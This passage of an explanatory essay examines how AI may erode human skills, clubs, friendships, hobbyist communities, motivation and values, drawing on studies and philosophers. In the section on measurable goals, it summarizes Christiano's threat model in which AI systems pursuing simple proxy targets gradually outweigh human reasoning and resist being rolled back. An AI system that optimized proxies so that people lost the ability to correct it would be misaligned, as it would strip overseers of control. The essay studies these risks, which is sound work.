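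The Polish figures give little evidence that reallocation helped. If it had, one would expect the same doctors to find more adenomas with AI than they did before they had it, but the rate was 28.4 percent before AI and 25.3 percent with it. The change in workload makes this comparison uncertain too. Autopilot also only partly supports their argument, because airlines still train pilots to fly by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar training for doctors, who would regularly work or do simulations with the AI off.

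Some machines take over more of a task than a calculator does, which makes any loss of skill more serious. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves a pupil to decide which sum to do. A chatbot can choose the method, carry it out, explain it and write up the answer, which leaves less for the pupil to move on to. Liu and colleagues add that people still need some skills that a machine can perform in order to learn others. A pupil who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator.

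It also matters whether anyone can take over when the tool fails. The accountant's firm can survive the hundredth day if an older colleague still knows how to check the books. If every firm uses the same software and the older accountants have retired, a single fault could leave them all with no one who can do so. Never-skilling is therefore the greater danger over several decades. The Polish doctors had all learned colonoscopy without AI, but the doctors who replace them may not have.

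Losing a skill also does more harm if people need it to judge the tool. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check an AI's work. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Losing such a skill matters less where another program can test the result. But no program can settle whether an AI's advice to leave a partner was good, and someone who has always asked for such advice may find it hard to judge.

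People also value some skills for their own sake, such as working through a hard problem, and a better tool doesn't force anyone to give these up. Millions of people still play chess, although computers have beaten the best human players for decades. The greater risk is to people who would have come to love an activity but never practise it enough to do so.

The studies provide little evidence about that, because they mostly measured test scores. Shen and Tamkin did ask how much people had enjoyed the tasks, and both groups reported enjoying them. The group with AI also felt that it had learned less, so its members were at least partly aware of the loss. But the participants were adults who already programmed regularly, and the session took about an hour, so the study can't show whether someone who starts programming with an assistant at fourteen will ever find out that she likes fixing her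 own mistakes.

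## Relationships, communities and work that lose their place

Much of what Omohundro named, including friendship, family and cooperation, depends on other people taking part, so someone can lose it without ever using the technology that replaced it. A programmer who enjoys fixing her own mistakes can keep doing so whatever her colleagues choose, but a singer who enjoys her choir needs the other members to turn up.

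Researchers have measured how chatbots affect loneliness and how AI help affects motivation, mostly in studies lasting a few weeks or less. The evidence about communities is mainly testimony from their members, and a life in which few people need to work is still a forecast.

### How a club can close although most members liked it

Suppose a board game club has 20 members and needs at least six people each week to pay for its room. Each member values an evening there at one point for each other person who comes, so with full attendance it is worth 19 points. Everyone comes because evenings at home are dull. Then an AI opponent appears that plays well and chats pleasantly, and some members like it more than others do.

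| Members | An evening at home with the AI is worth | The club is worth, when they decide | Change from the old evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 20 | 19 | +1 |
| Second four | 16 | 15 | −3 |
| Third four | 12 | 11 | −7 |
| Fourth four | 8 | 7 | −11 |
| Last four | 2 | 3, but they can't pay for the room | −17 |

The first four each gain a point by staying at home. That leaves 16 people at the club, so an evening there is now worth only 15 points, and the second four do better at home too. The third four then leave for the same reason, followed by the fourth. The last four would still come, but four people can't pay for the room. Everyone chose the better evening available to them, yet 16 of the 20 members end up worse off, and the group's total falls from 380 points to 232.

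If the first four had valued the AI slightly less, at 18 instead of 20, nobody would have left. Reopening the club is also harder than keeping it open. If the other 16 agreed to start again, an evening would be worth 15 to each of them, the second four would again prefer their 16 at home, and the club would fall apart as before. It can reopen only if the first four come back too. Each of them would then lose one point, while the others would gain 152 points in total. But the first four are satisfied with their evenings and may not know that anyone else is dissatisfied.

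The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar pattern in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), using a seminar that dwindles because each person's attendance depends on how many others come. The club example leaves out things that can keep real members coming, such as loyalty, annual fees and a friend who phones to ask where they were. Some activities also improve when people leave, since a tennis court gets easier to book. The example also leaves out non-members, such as someone who lives an hour from the nearest club and now has an opponent without having lost anything.

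### Chatbots, loneliness and time with other people

Friendship needs only two people, but it can be replaced in the same way. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to type or to speak with one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal matters or not. Only 981 people completed the study.

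On average, these people became very slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Those who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the differences were tiny. Someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average ended the month about 0.03 points lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4.

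Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could have caused the average changes. Participants also decided how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to use ChatGPT. More than 60 percent of the original group was missing, so the people who stayed may have been those who got on best with the chatbot.

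The evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness is clearest over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a session with a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. Another experiment found relief on each day of a week.

There is less evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness over two weeks or more. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day for two weeks, some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood but reduced loneliness no more than the diary did.

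The chatbot in that trial expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks it still lacked something because the students could get support from it but had no chance to give any back. Her colleague Elizabeth Dunn cautions that students have plenty of people around them, and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

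In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either using Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the companion in a follow-up four weeks later.

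Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it friendlier or more distant, then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. About 89 percent finished, which makes dropout much less of a concern. The friendlier versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Over the month, participants grew sadder about ending the conversations, and more so with the friendlier versions. Those who discussed personal matters finished in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

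None of these trials lasted longer than a month. Longer studies have followed people who chose to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question, but the researchers found no such effect on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* quotes Dunn's view that the influence may run both ways, but the study's evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness comes only from the single question about isolation.

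In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They lost the other 63 percent largely because many had left the website used to recruit them. Users who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with people only in that survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced human company or users turned to them because they already lacked it.

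Zhang and colleagues also point out that when someone spends an evening with a chatbot, a friend or partner may lose company too. A survey of chatbot users leaves that person out. Researchers would have the same problem if they studied the board game club by interviewing only the first four people to leave, who would all truthfully report a better evening. Existing studies may therefore miss part of the loss, though nobody knows how large that part is.

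The best evidence that AI displaces human company is an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Two weeks after going back to AI, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

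Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT as a friend, and about 84 percent said they mostly used it for productivity. During the break, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If AI displaces human contact this way, a friendly persona matters less than the small questions people no longer ask a colleague or a brother-in-law. Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies social networks in education, predicted something similar in *Heart & Soul*, a collection of expert essays from Imagining the Digital Future. She expects AI to disrupt human networks partly by offering help on demand that outcompetes help from people.

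The effect on loneliness was small, and chance alone would produce one that large about three times in a hundred. The participants knew what they had given up, and some may have gone out more because they were in an experiment. The researchers also did not ask the brother-in-law whether he welcomed the call. Still, this trial supports the displacement argument better than the surveys do, because the participants did not choose how long to stop.

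### The hobbyists of decomp.dev

A community can also lose its place when outsiders no longer need what it makes. Decompiling a video game means rebuilding its source code from the finished program. According to Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), speedrunners use the rebuilt code to find glitches, archivists to recover lost code, and other hobbyists to run old games on new machines. Some people decompile games just for the challenge. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* explains that decomp.dev, a website founded in 2024, tracked such projects and used progress bars to motivate contributors.

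In October 2026 the site's pseudonymous operator, Encounter, announced that the site was closing and wrote that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. AI models had made the work far quicker, which Encounter considered a benefit when people guided and reviewed what the models wrote.

Encounter objected to how some people used the speed of AI. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), they copied other people's half-finished projects, completed them with AI and contributed almost nothing back. Some of the original teams had decided against AI for legal or ethical reasons, while others used it but didn't want careless contributions. Opportunists raced to release barely working PC versions while members were still doing the hard part. The progress bars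 had been fun when every fraction of a percent took effort, but Encounter now saw them as "a hollow numbers game".

The closure was less complete than the headlines suggest. Rétrologie specifies that the site is closing its public index, and individual projects can continue without one. But *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some decompilation communities have given up altogether. All of this is testimony, much of it from a single organizer, and it doesn't show how many contributors left or whether those who did were sorry to leave.

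Unlike the club's members, the hobbyists did not leave for a more enjoyable evening at home. They had been producing both the code and the experience of working it out together. AI now supplies the code with little effort, and a player who only wants an old game in widescreen is better off. But some hobbyists probably joined for the code and stayed for the puzzle, and someone who wants a PC version no longer has to join a team to get one. Encounter also wrote that these communities existed mainly to understand how the games worked, and people who generate an instant port often have no idea how it works.

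### Go players and mathematicians

Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in November 2019. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game, and that much of people's awe at creativity and originality had disappeared since AI arrived. Lee had also fallen out with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

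Fan Hui, then the European champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months before Lee's defeat and reacted quite differently. He told Wired that playing the program had changed how he saw Go, and his world ranking rose from 633rd to the 300s. He was also advising DeepMind at the time, a more interesting role than most defeated players get.

Measurements of play support Fan's side. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo, players made better moves and more original ones. This doesn't contradict what Lee said about the game's meaning to him, but it suggests that his sense of vanishing originality didn't describe how others were playing.

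William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), written before modern AI, gives a useful first-hand account of mathematicians leaving a field after rapid progress. As a young man, Thurston quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians began to leave the subject. They advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", though he believed that many good questions remained. He decided that people left partly because he had supplied answers when they wanted understanding. In his next field he proved fewer theorems and put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and that field grew.

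Thurston's account shows that people can leave a field before its problems run out because they expect somebody else to solve them first. It also offers some hope, since he changed the outcome by changing how he shared his work. An AI system that proves theorems quickly could cause people to leave many fields at once. Whether it could also help keep people in those fields depends on how well they can learn from its proofs and whether they still meet to discuss them.

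### Motivation at work

Most people have less choice about their work than about their hobbies, and a job can survive while a machine takes over the interesting part. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Scientific Reports, 2025), Suqing Wu and colleagues ran four online experiments, with 3,562 people in total, to test how people feel after working with AI. In a typical experiment, people first wrote something such as a performance review, with or without ChatGPT, and then did a different task alone.

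The group with ChatGPT did better on the first task but not on the second. When they switched to working alone, they felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) fell by 11 percent on average, and their boredom rose by 20 percent. People who had worked alone throughout changed little.

This has at least two possible explanations. AI may have taken over the interesting parts of the first task, or the second task may have felt slow by comparison. If the second explanation is right, someone who uses AI all day would rarely notice any boredom, because they would rarely go back to working alone. The experiments used short tasks that participants had no stake in, so we can't infer from them what happens to a person who cares about a job and uses AI in it for a year. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers with an AI assistant did enjoy their tasks.

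A widely reported finding that seemed to supply the missing long-term evidence should be disregarded. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported in a paper that 82 percent of scientists at a large materials company had become less satisfied with their work after the firm introduced AI, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data. The remaining evidence is testimony, such as Koebler's report that software developers describe a malaise as they watch AI progress. He also says that their job opportunities are shrinking, so it is hard to tell lost interest from fear of losing an income.

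### The case for a life beyond work

The philosopher John Danaher argues that work is not good for most people. If he is right, losing their place in it is not a misfortune for them. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he describes employers' control over workers' lives, insecure contracts, unequal pay and jobs that extend into evenings and weekends. Individual workers can do little about these conditions because they have to compete with one another. He concludes that people should welcome machines that take over most paid work, provided everyone still has an income.

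Danaher accepts that even then, people would lose chances to achieve something that matters if machines also made the discoveries and solved the important problems. He suggests that they could find achievement in games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined broadly as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. For example, a mountaineer could take a helicopter to the summit but prefers to climb. On this view, mathematics could remain worth doing as a game long after machines had solved its problems.

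Lee Sedol's testimony complicates this argument, because he stopped enjoying Go even though it was already a game. But Lee was trying to be the best in the world, and hardly any of the millions of people who play Go or chess ever hoped for that. Danaher's future may suit amateurs better than champions. It would also suit people who dislike their jobs better than those who, like Thurston, were lucky enough to be paid for something they loved.

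In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a more extreme case, in which technology makes practical effort unnecessary even outside work. Machines raise children better than parents do, and a pill replaces exercise. He thinks such a life could still contain pleasure, beauty and purposes that people set for themselves. Some tasks would also still need a particular person. If a friend wants you to give the speech at her wedding, a machine can't do it for you, however well it speaks. This kind of purpose depends on people still wanting things from one another, and the participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial seem to have done so more once they gave up AI.

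Both books make forecasts that research on unemployment can test only roughly. Marie Jahoda and colleagues found that after the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, residents had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books. But the residents were also desperately poor, a condition neither philosopher proposes.

*Time as a Network Good* (2014), by Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim, is more encouraging for Danaher. Young and Lim used survey data from more than 500,000 Americans and found that unemployed people's mood rose at the weekend almost as much as workers' did, although they were free all week. Much of the value of free time seems to come from having it when other people do. Someone out of work who now spends Tuesday alone would have company that day in a society with a three-day week. The unhappiness of unemployed people today may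 therefore make a future with less work look worse than it would be.

That benefit depends on people spending the time together. The members of the board game club all had the same evening free. A shorter working week would have given them more free evenings together, but it would not have given the first four to leave any reason to come back.

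## Measures and habits: how people come to want something else

The members who left the board game club still wanted company and a good game, but they found a version they liked better at home. The fourth step of Omohundro's argument is about people whose wants change, so that they wouldn't go back even if the old evenings returned. Hardly anyone decides to make such a change. People may start chasing a score instead of what it measures, stop wanting what they can't have, or pick up opinions from an AI model that learned them from other people.

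### When a score replaces an aim

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's tour of Europe with two old friends who both wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they canceled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

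He calls this value capture, and his definition has three conditions:

- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, usually a number.
- That version, exactly as they found it, comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

People can use a number without being captured by it. Someone might buy a Fitbit to feel healthier, ask after a few months whether it has worked, and put it in a drawer if it hasn't. That person is still judging the Fitbit by their own idea of health. Capture also doesn't require force or trickery, since many people buy a Fitbit because they want the number to motivate them.

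People can also be captured without changing how they describe their values. Nguyen's example is an academic who would still say she cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each of her articles by how often others cite it. A survey about her values would not detect the change.

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the US News law school rankings. Before the rankings, law schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby. Applicants had to work out which kind of school they wanted, and so what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to want the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one that would take them. Schools that kept unusual missions fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most gave up those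 missions.

The schools' behavior doesn't show that anybody's values changed, because competitive pressure explains it well enough. Nguyen thinks the applicants' values did change. But Espeland and Sauder studied applicants through their online discussions, and employers look at rankings too, so some applicants who sounded as if they valued rank for its own sake may have been worried about finding a job.

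The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a better test in one respect, because no money depended on it. The committee behind it published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to move up the list, though they may only have wanted the prestige. These cases are good evidence that people follow numbers, but weaker evidence that they stop caring about what the numbers leave out.

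### Better tools for what people can count

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would make this problem much worse. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help has succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between improving people's reported satisfaction and helping them live a good life, and between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

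Institutions already favor goals they can measure, a tendency Goertzel complained about in school testing. Machine learning can search through a vast number of strategies for reaching such goals, so Christiano expects their advantage over goals that are hard to measure to grow. He fears that people's reasoning about the future they want will eventually have little influence compared with systems that pursue simple targets.

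A small example shows how effort can shift from one goal to another. Suppose a librarian has 50 hours a month to divide between encouraging people to borrow books and running a reading group, and she cares equally about both. The good each activity does equals ten times the square root of the hours she gives it, so quadrupling the hours doubles the good. She gives each 25 hours, so each does 50 units of good.

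The library counts loans but doesn't measure what the reading group does. Then the librarian gets an AI tool that writes personal recommendations and learns which ones make people borrow. It doubles the loans she gets from the same hours, and a later version triples them. People return the extra books unopened, so they read no more than before. But she takes loans as a sign of reading, so she moves time from the reading group to the recommendations, where it seems to do the most good.

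| Effect of the tool on loans | Hours on loans | Hours on the group | Loans, in units | Real good from both activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Doubles them | 40 | 10 | 126 | 95 |
| Triples them | 45 | 5 | 201 | 89 |

She is doing four times as well as before by the library's records, but the good she does has fallen by 11 percent. If people had read the extra books, she would have been right to move her hours, and everyone would have benefited. The harm comes from the gap between books borrowed and books read, which the tool widened.

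The librarian's values haven't changed yet. If she came to care only about loans, she would close the reading group, spend all 50 hours on loans and do only 71 units of good. Her successor, having learned that the job is to increase the number of loans, might never think of starting a group. Nguyen's definition includes people like the successor, who adopt a ready-made value before working out their own.

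AI companies may already face this kind of gap. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied measure whether users are satisfied, but not whether they are handing over their judgment.

Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, doubted that such a situation could last. In a comment on Christiano's post, he argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users to maximize clicks. If people had already lost the power to undo such harms, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. He therefore expected the world to end up at one of these two extremes. Christiano's median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

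Shulman's objection is convincing for harms that people resent. The librarian could ask an AI system to find out how many of the borrowed books people had read, and then reopen the group. But she would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and a successor who cared only about loans would have no reason to ask.

### Wanting less of what is out of reach

People can also lose interest in something because they can't have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster named this process after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has formed an adaptive preference by adjusting his wishes to what is available. A member of the board game club that closed might likewise decide that its evenings had always been rather dull.

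Elster stressed that this happens without the fox's knowledge. A Buddhist who trains herself to want less has chosen to change and can explain why, but the fox has just found a way to feel less disappointed. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the country and the city, and come to prefer the city, will probably still prefer it when a cottage becomes available. The fox will probably like grapes again if someone lowers the branch. This suggests testing for adaptive preferences by bringing back the missing option and seeing whether people want it.

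Psychologists have observed people adapting within days. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin found that San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before. Views of Donald Trump shifted similarly around his inauguration in 2017. People had known for some time that both events were coming, so new information probably doesn't explain the changes. But these were small changes of opinion about public events, and they don't show that people would stop wanting close friends if friendship became harder to find.

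### How technology changes what people think is right

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe how technology can change what people think is good or right. They make no claim about whether morality itself changes. Of the six mechanisms they list, the most relevant here concern the options people have, what they give up to choose each one, and what they expect of one another.

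New options raise questions that nobody had to answer before. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a patient's body going after the brain had stopped working, and so preserve organs for donation. Doctors and ethicists had to decide whether this was acceptable, and in doing so they developed a new concept of death, brain death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that such concepts then help determine a technology's moral effects. For example, a doctor faces a different decision if they think of a patient as already dead rather than dying.

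Technology can also change what people owe one another. When telephones were attached to walls, people couldn't be reached when they were out. With a cell phone, they may have to explain why they didn't answer. Washing machines may have given women time for paid work and led others to expect it of them. Some historians argue instead that the machines raised standards of cleanliness and kept women at home doing more laundry. Danaher and Sætra don't take sides, but on either account the machine changed what families expected.

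Their main example of changing costs is contraception. They cite estimates that it cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85 percent to less than 5 percent. That weakened one practical reason for the taboo on sex before marriage. US regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. An analysis of national surveys by Jean Twenge and colleagues (2015) found that about 29 percent of Americans said premarital sex was "not wrong at all" in the early 1970s, and 58 percent said so by 2010–2012.

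This fits the account, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from contraception. The surveys began more than ten years after the pill arrived, in a period when women's education and employment were also changing quickly. Twenge and colleagues also found that Americans became less accepting of married people having sex with someone else. Contraception had made affairs less likely to lead to pregnancy too, so if practical risks alone decided people's moral beliefs, Americans should have become more accepting of affairs. People seem to have dropped a norm whose practical purpose had weakened but kept one that protected trust between spouses, which they still cared about.

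Beliefs can adjust when people gain an option, as in this case, as well as when they lose one, as Elster's fox did. Many people regard this change as progress, but the same process could also affect customs that people would miss. Writing a friend a birthday letter shows care partly because it takes effort. If AI writes a good one in a second, friends may stop expecting letters from each other, and then stop thinking that the effort mattered. Contraception shows that moral beliefs can change a great deal within fifty years. But the norm against affairs survived, which suggests that friends might find another way to show they care.

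### When people and models learn from each other

AI models learn from what people write, and people now read a great deal of what models write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this loop could entrench people's existing opinions and make them less varied. It could end in lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse even if people come to regret it.

In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and a group of users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes imperfect measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat its report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on.

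Whether this gets out of hand depends on the number of users and on how much each side trusts the other. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of the weight. The group ends up confidently wrong if:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 on both sides, the product of the three numbers is exactly 1, so each unit of confidence the AI sends out comes back as one unit. If trust on both sides rises to 0.12, each unit comes back as 1.44, and after five rounds the confidence has grown more than sixfold. If trust falls to 0.08, only about a tenth of the confidence remains after five rounds, and the users' own measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth.

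The threshold looks alarmingly low for an AI with a billion users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows. In their model, users also never talk to one another, and the AI learns only from them. Real chatbots also learn from books and experiments, and real users sometimes check what they read.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. Copies of the model played 100 people with different opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who summarized the group's opinions and reported them back. On each of the four topics tested, the group drifted to an extreme position and stayed there. However, because all the participants were copies of one model, they may have agreed far more readily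 than 100 people would.

The researchers took real conversations from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on morality, politics and religion.

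Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend in diversity turned downward at all three model version changes for which the researchers had data. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six analyses also pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might, for example, be better at certain tasks and so attract more questions about them. The study measured only what people typed to a chatbot, and someone who asks it about fewer moral topics may be discussing the others with friends.

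### Assistants that hold people to their old values

A personal assistant that learns one user's values could have almost the opposite effect from a shared adviser that pulls everyone together. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled this at Google DeepMind. In their model, circumstances keep changing, and people gradually adjust their values to suit. But each person has an assistant whose picture of them is always slightly out of date, and which pulls them back toward what they valued before. In the simplest case, with one person, the person's lag behind circumstances, measured in time steps, is:

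(*a* + *b*) / (*b* × *w*)

Here *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *b* is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from circumstances. With the researchers' usual settings (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. Without any pull from the assistant, the lag would be 20 steps. Raising the pull to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps, while keeping the original pull and making the assistant update five times as fast reduces it to 24.

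Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it agrees with them. If a person and an assistant both fall behind changing circumstances, they still agree, so the person sees no reason to stop using it. In simulations, groups with strongly influential assistants took much longer to recover from a sudden change in circumstances.

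Tomašev and colleagues treat falling behind as a harm because they assume that some set of values suits the circumstances best. But the same lag could help with the problem Omohundro worries about. If circumstances were making friendship less useful, an assistant that reminded people how much they used to enjoy seeing their friends would help preserve something they might otherwise stop wanting. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social trend can be morally necessary. Their equations show how an assistant could slow a change in values, but not whether real assistants do this or whether people would be better off.

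### Is AI already narrowing what people write?

Most of the recent tests have studied writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. About half of the 55 used it only for information or advice, or not at all, while the others had it generate much of the text.

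The heavy users' essays resembled one another closely. Heavy users were 69 percent more likely to stay neutral on the question than people who had no chatbot. They also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them. The light users' essays were much like those of people without a chatbot.

People chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write. To get around this problem, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three AI models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small revisions that went in many directions, while the models made larger ones that went in much the same direction as one another, even when the researchers asked only for grammar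 corrections. The models sometimes changed the student's conclusion.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that traces of authors' native languages have become fainter in research abstracts since language models spread, and fainter still when a model rewrites the text. Many people who write in a second language would welcome that. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which ideas from AI made individual stories better but more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but readers ended up with less variety.

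It is less clear that AI narrows what people think, since an author can publish a neutral essay and still hold a strong opinion. But writing can also affect opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Jakesch and others (2023) in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on a policy issue.

Some evidence points the other way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) mentions an experiment on revising stories in which AI-only groups lost variety, while groups of people and AI kept a better balance. In another, mixed groups seemed to end up less polarized, which may be healthy but can also mean that people have become more alike. There is fairly good evidence that heavy use of AI makes writing more uniform, but nobody has yet followed the whole loop, from people to models and back, long enough to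 see whether any of the changes become hard to reverse.

### When it becomes hard to go back

A change in what people want need not be permanent, but it becomes harder to reverse as the people who remember the old practice die. If only people who were at least 20 when the practice ended knew it well, the youngest of them will be 80 sixty years later. Books and recordings help, and an AI tutor might one day teach a forgotten craft quite well, but some things are easier to learn from a person who does them.

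By the 1970s, no one in Hawaii still knew the traditional way of navigating the open ocean by stars and swells, without instruments. When a group built a traditional canoe and sailed it from Hawaii to Tahiti in 1976, they relied on Mau Piailug, a navigator from the small Micronesian island of Satawal. He later taught a young Hawaiian, Nainoa Thompson, who navigated the same voyage himself in 1980. The revival succeeded because people in Hawaii still wanted it and because one distant island had kept the skill. If everyone relies on the same few AI models and gives up the same practices at about the same time, there may be no one left who can teach those practices.

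Institutions can make it hard for people to return to their earlier values, even when they want to. In November 2022 Yale's law school, long at the top of the US News rankings, stopped supplying data for them, and dozens of other schools followed. US News changed its formula and kept ranking them all. The protest shows that not everyone had adopted the rankings as their own standard. But a school that returned to its old mission would still have to persuade applicants, donors and employers to stop looking at its rank.

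The hardest obstacle to reversing a loss may be that people don't want to reverse it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a future in which humans can't roll back changes because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world don't want them to. By "people" he meant AI systems. If the loss is gradual, those who don't want to go back could be actual people who are content with what they have.

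If people's preferences are adaptive in Elster's sense, bringing back the missing option might make them want it again. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks started asking others for help again. But they were adults who had learned to ask a colleague or a brother-in-law long before ChatGPT existed. A child who has always asked an AI assistant would be learning to ask people for the first time, and someone else would have to think that worth teaching.

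## Whether a change in what people value is a loss

The value of teaching a child to ask people for help depends on whose standards one uses, and standards change. Goertzel had this problem in mind when he told Omohundro that humanity is a moving target. He said that people today differ from people 500 or 5,000 years ago, and that the descendants of people today will doubtless be dramatically different again. He still saw some continuity through these changes, which he attributed partly to fundamental human values.

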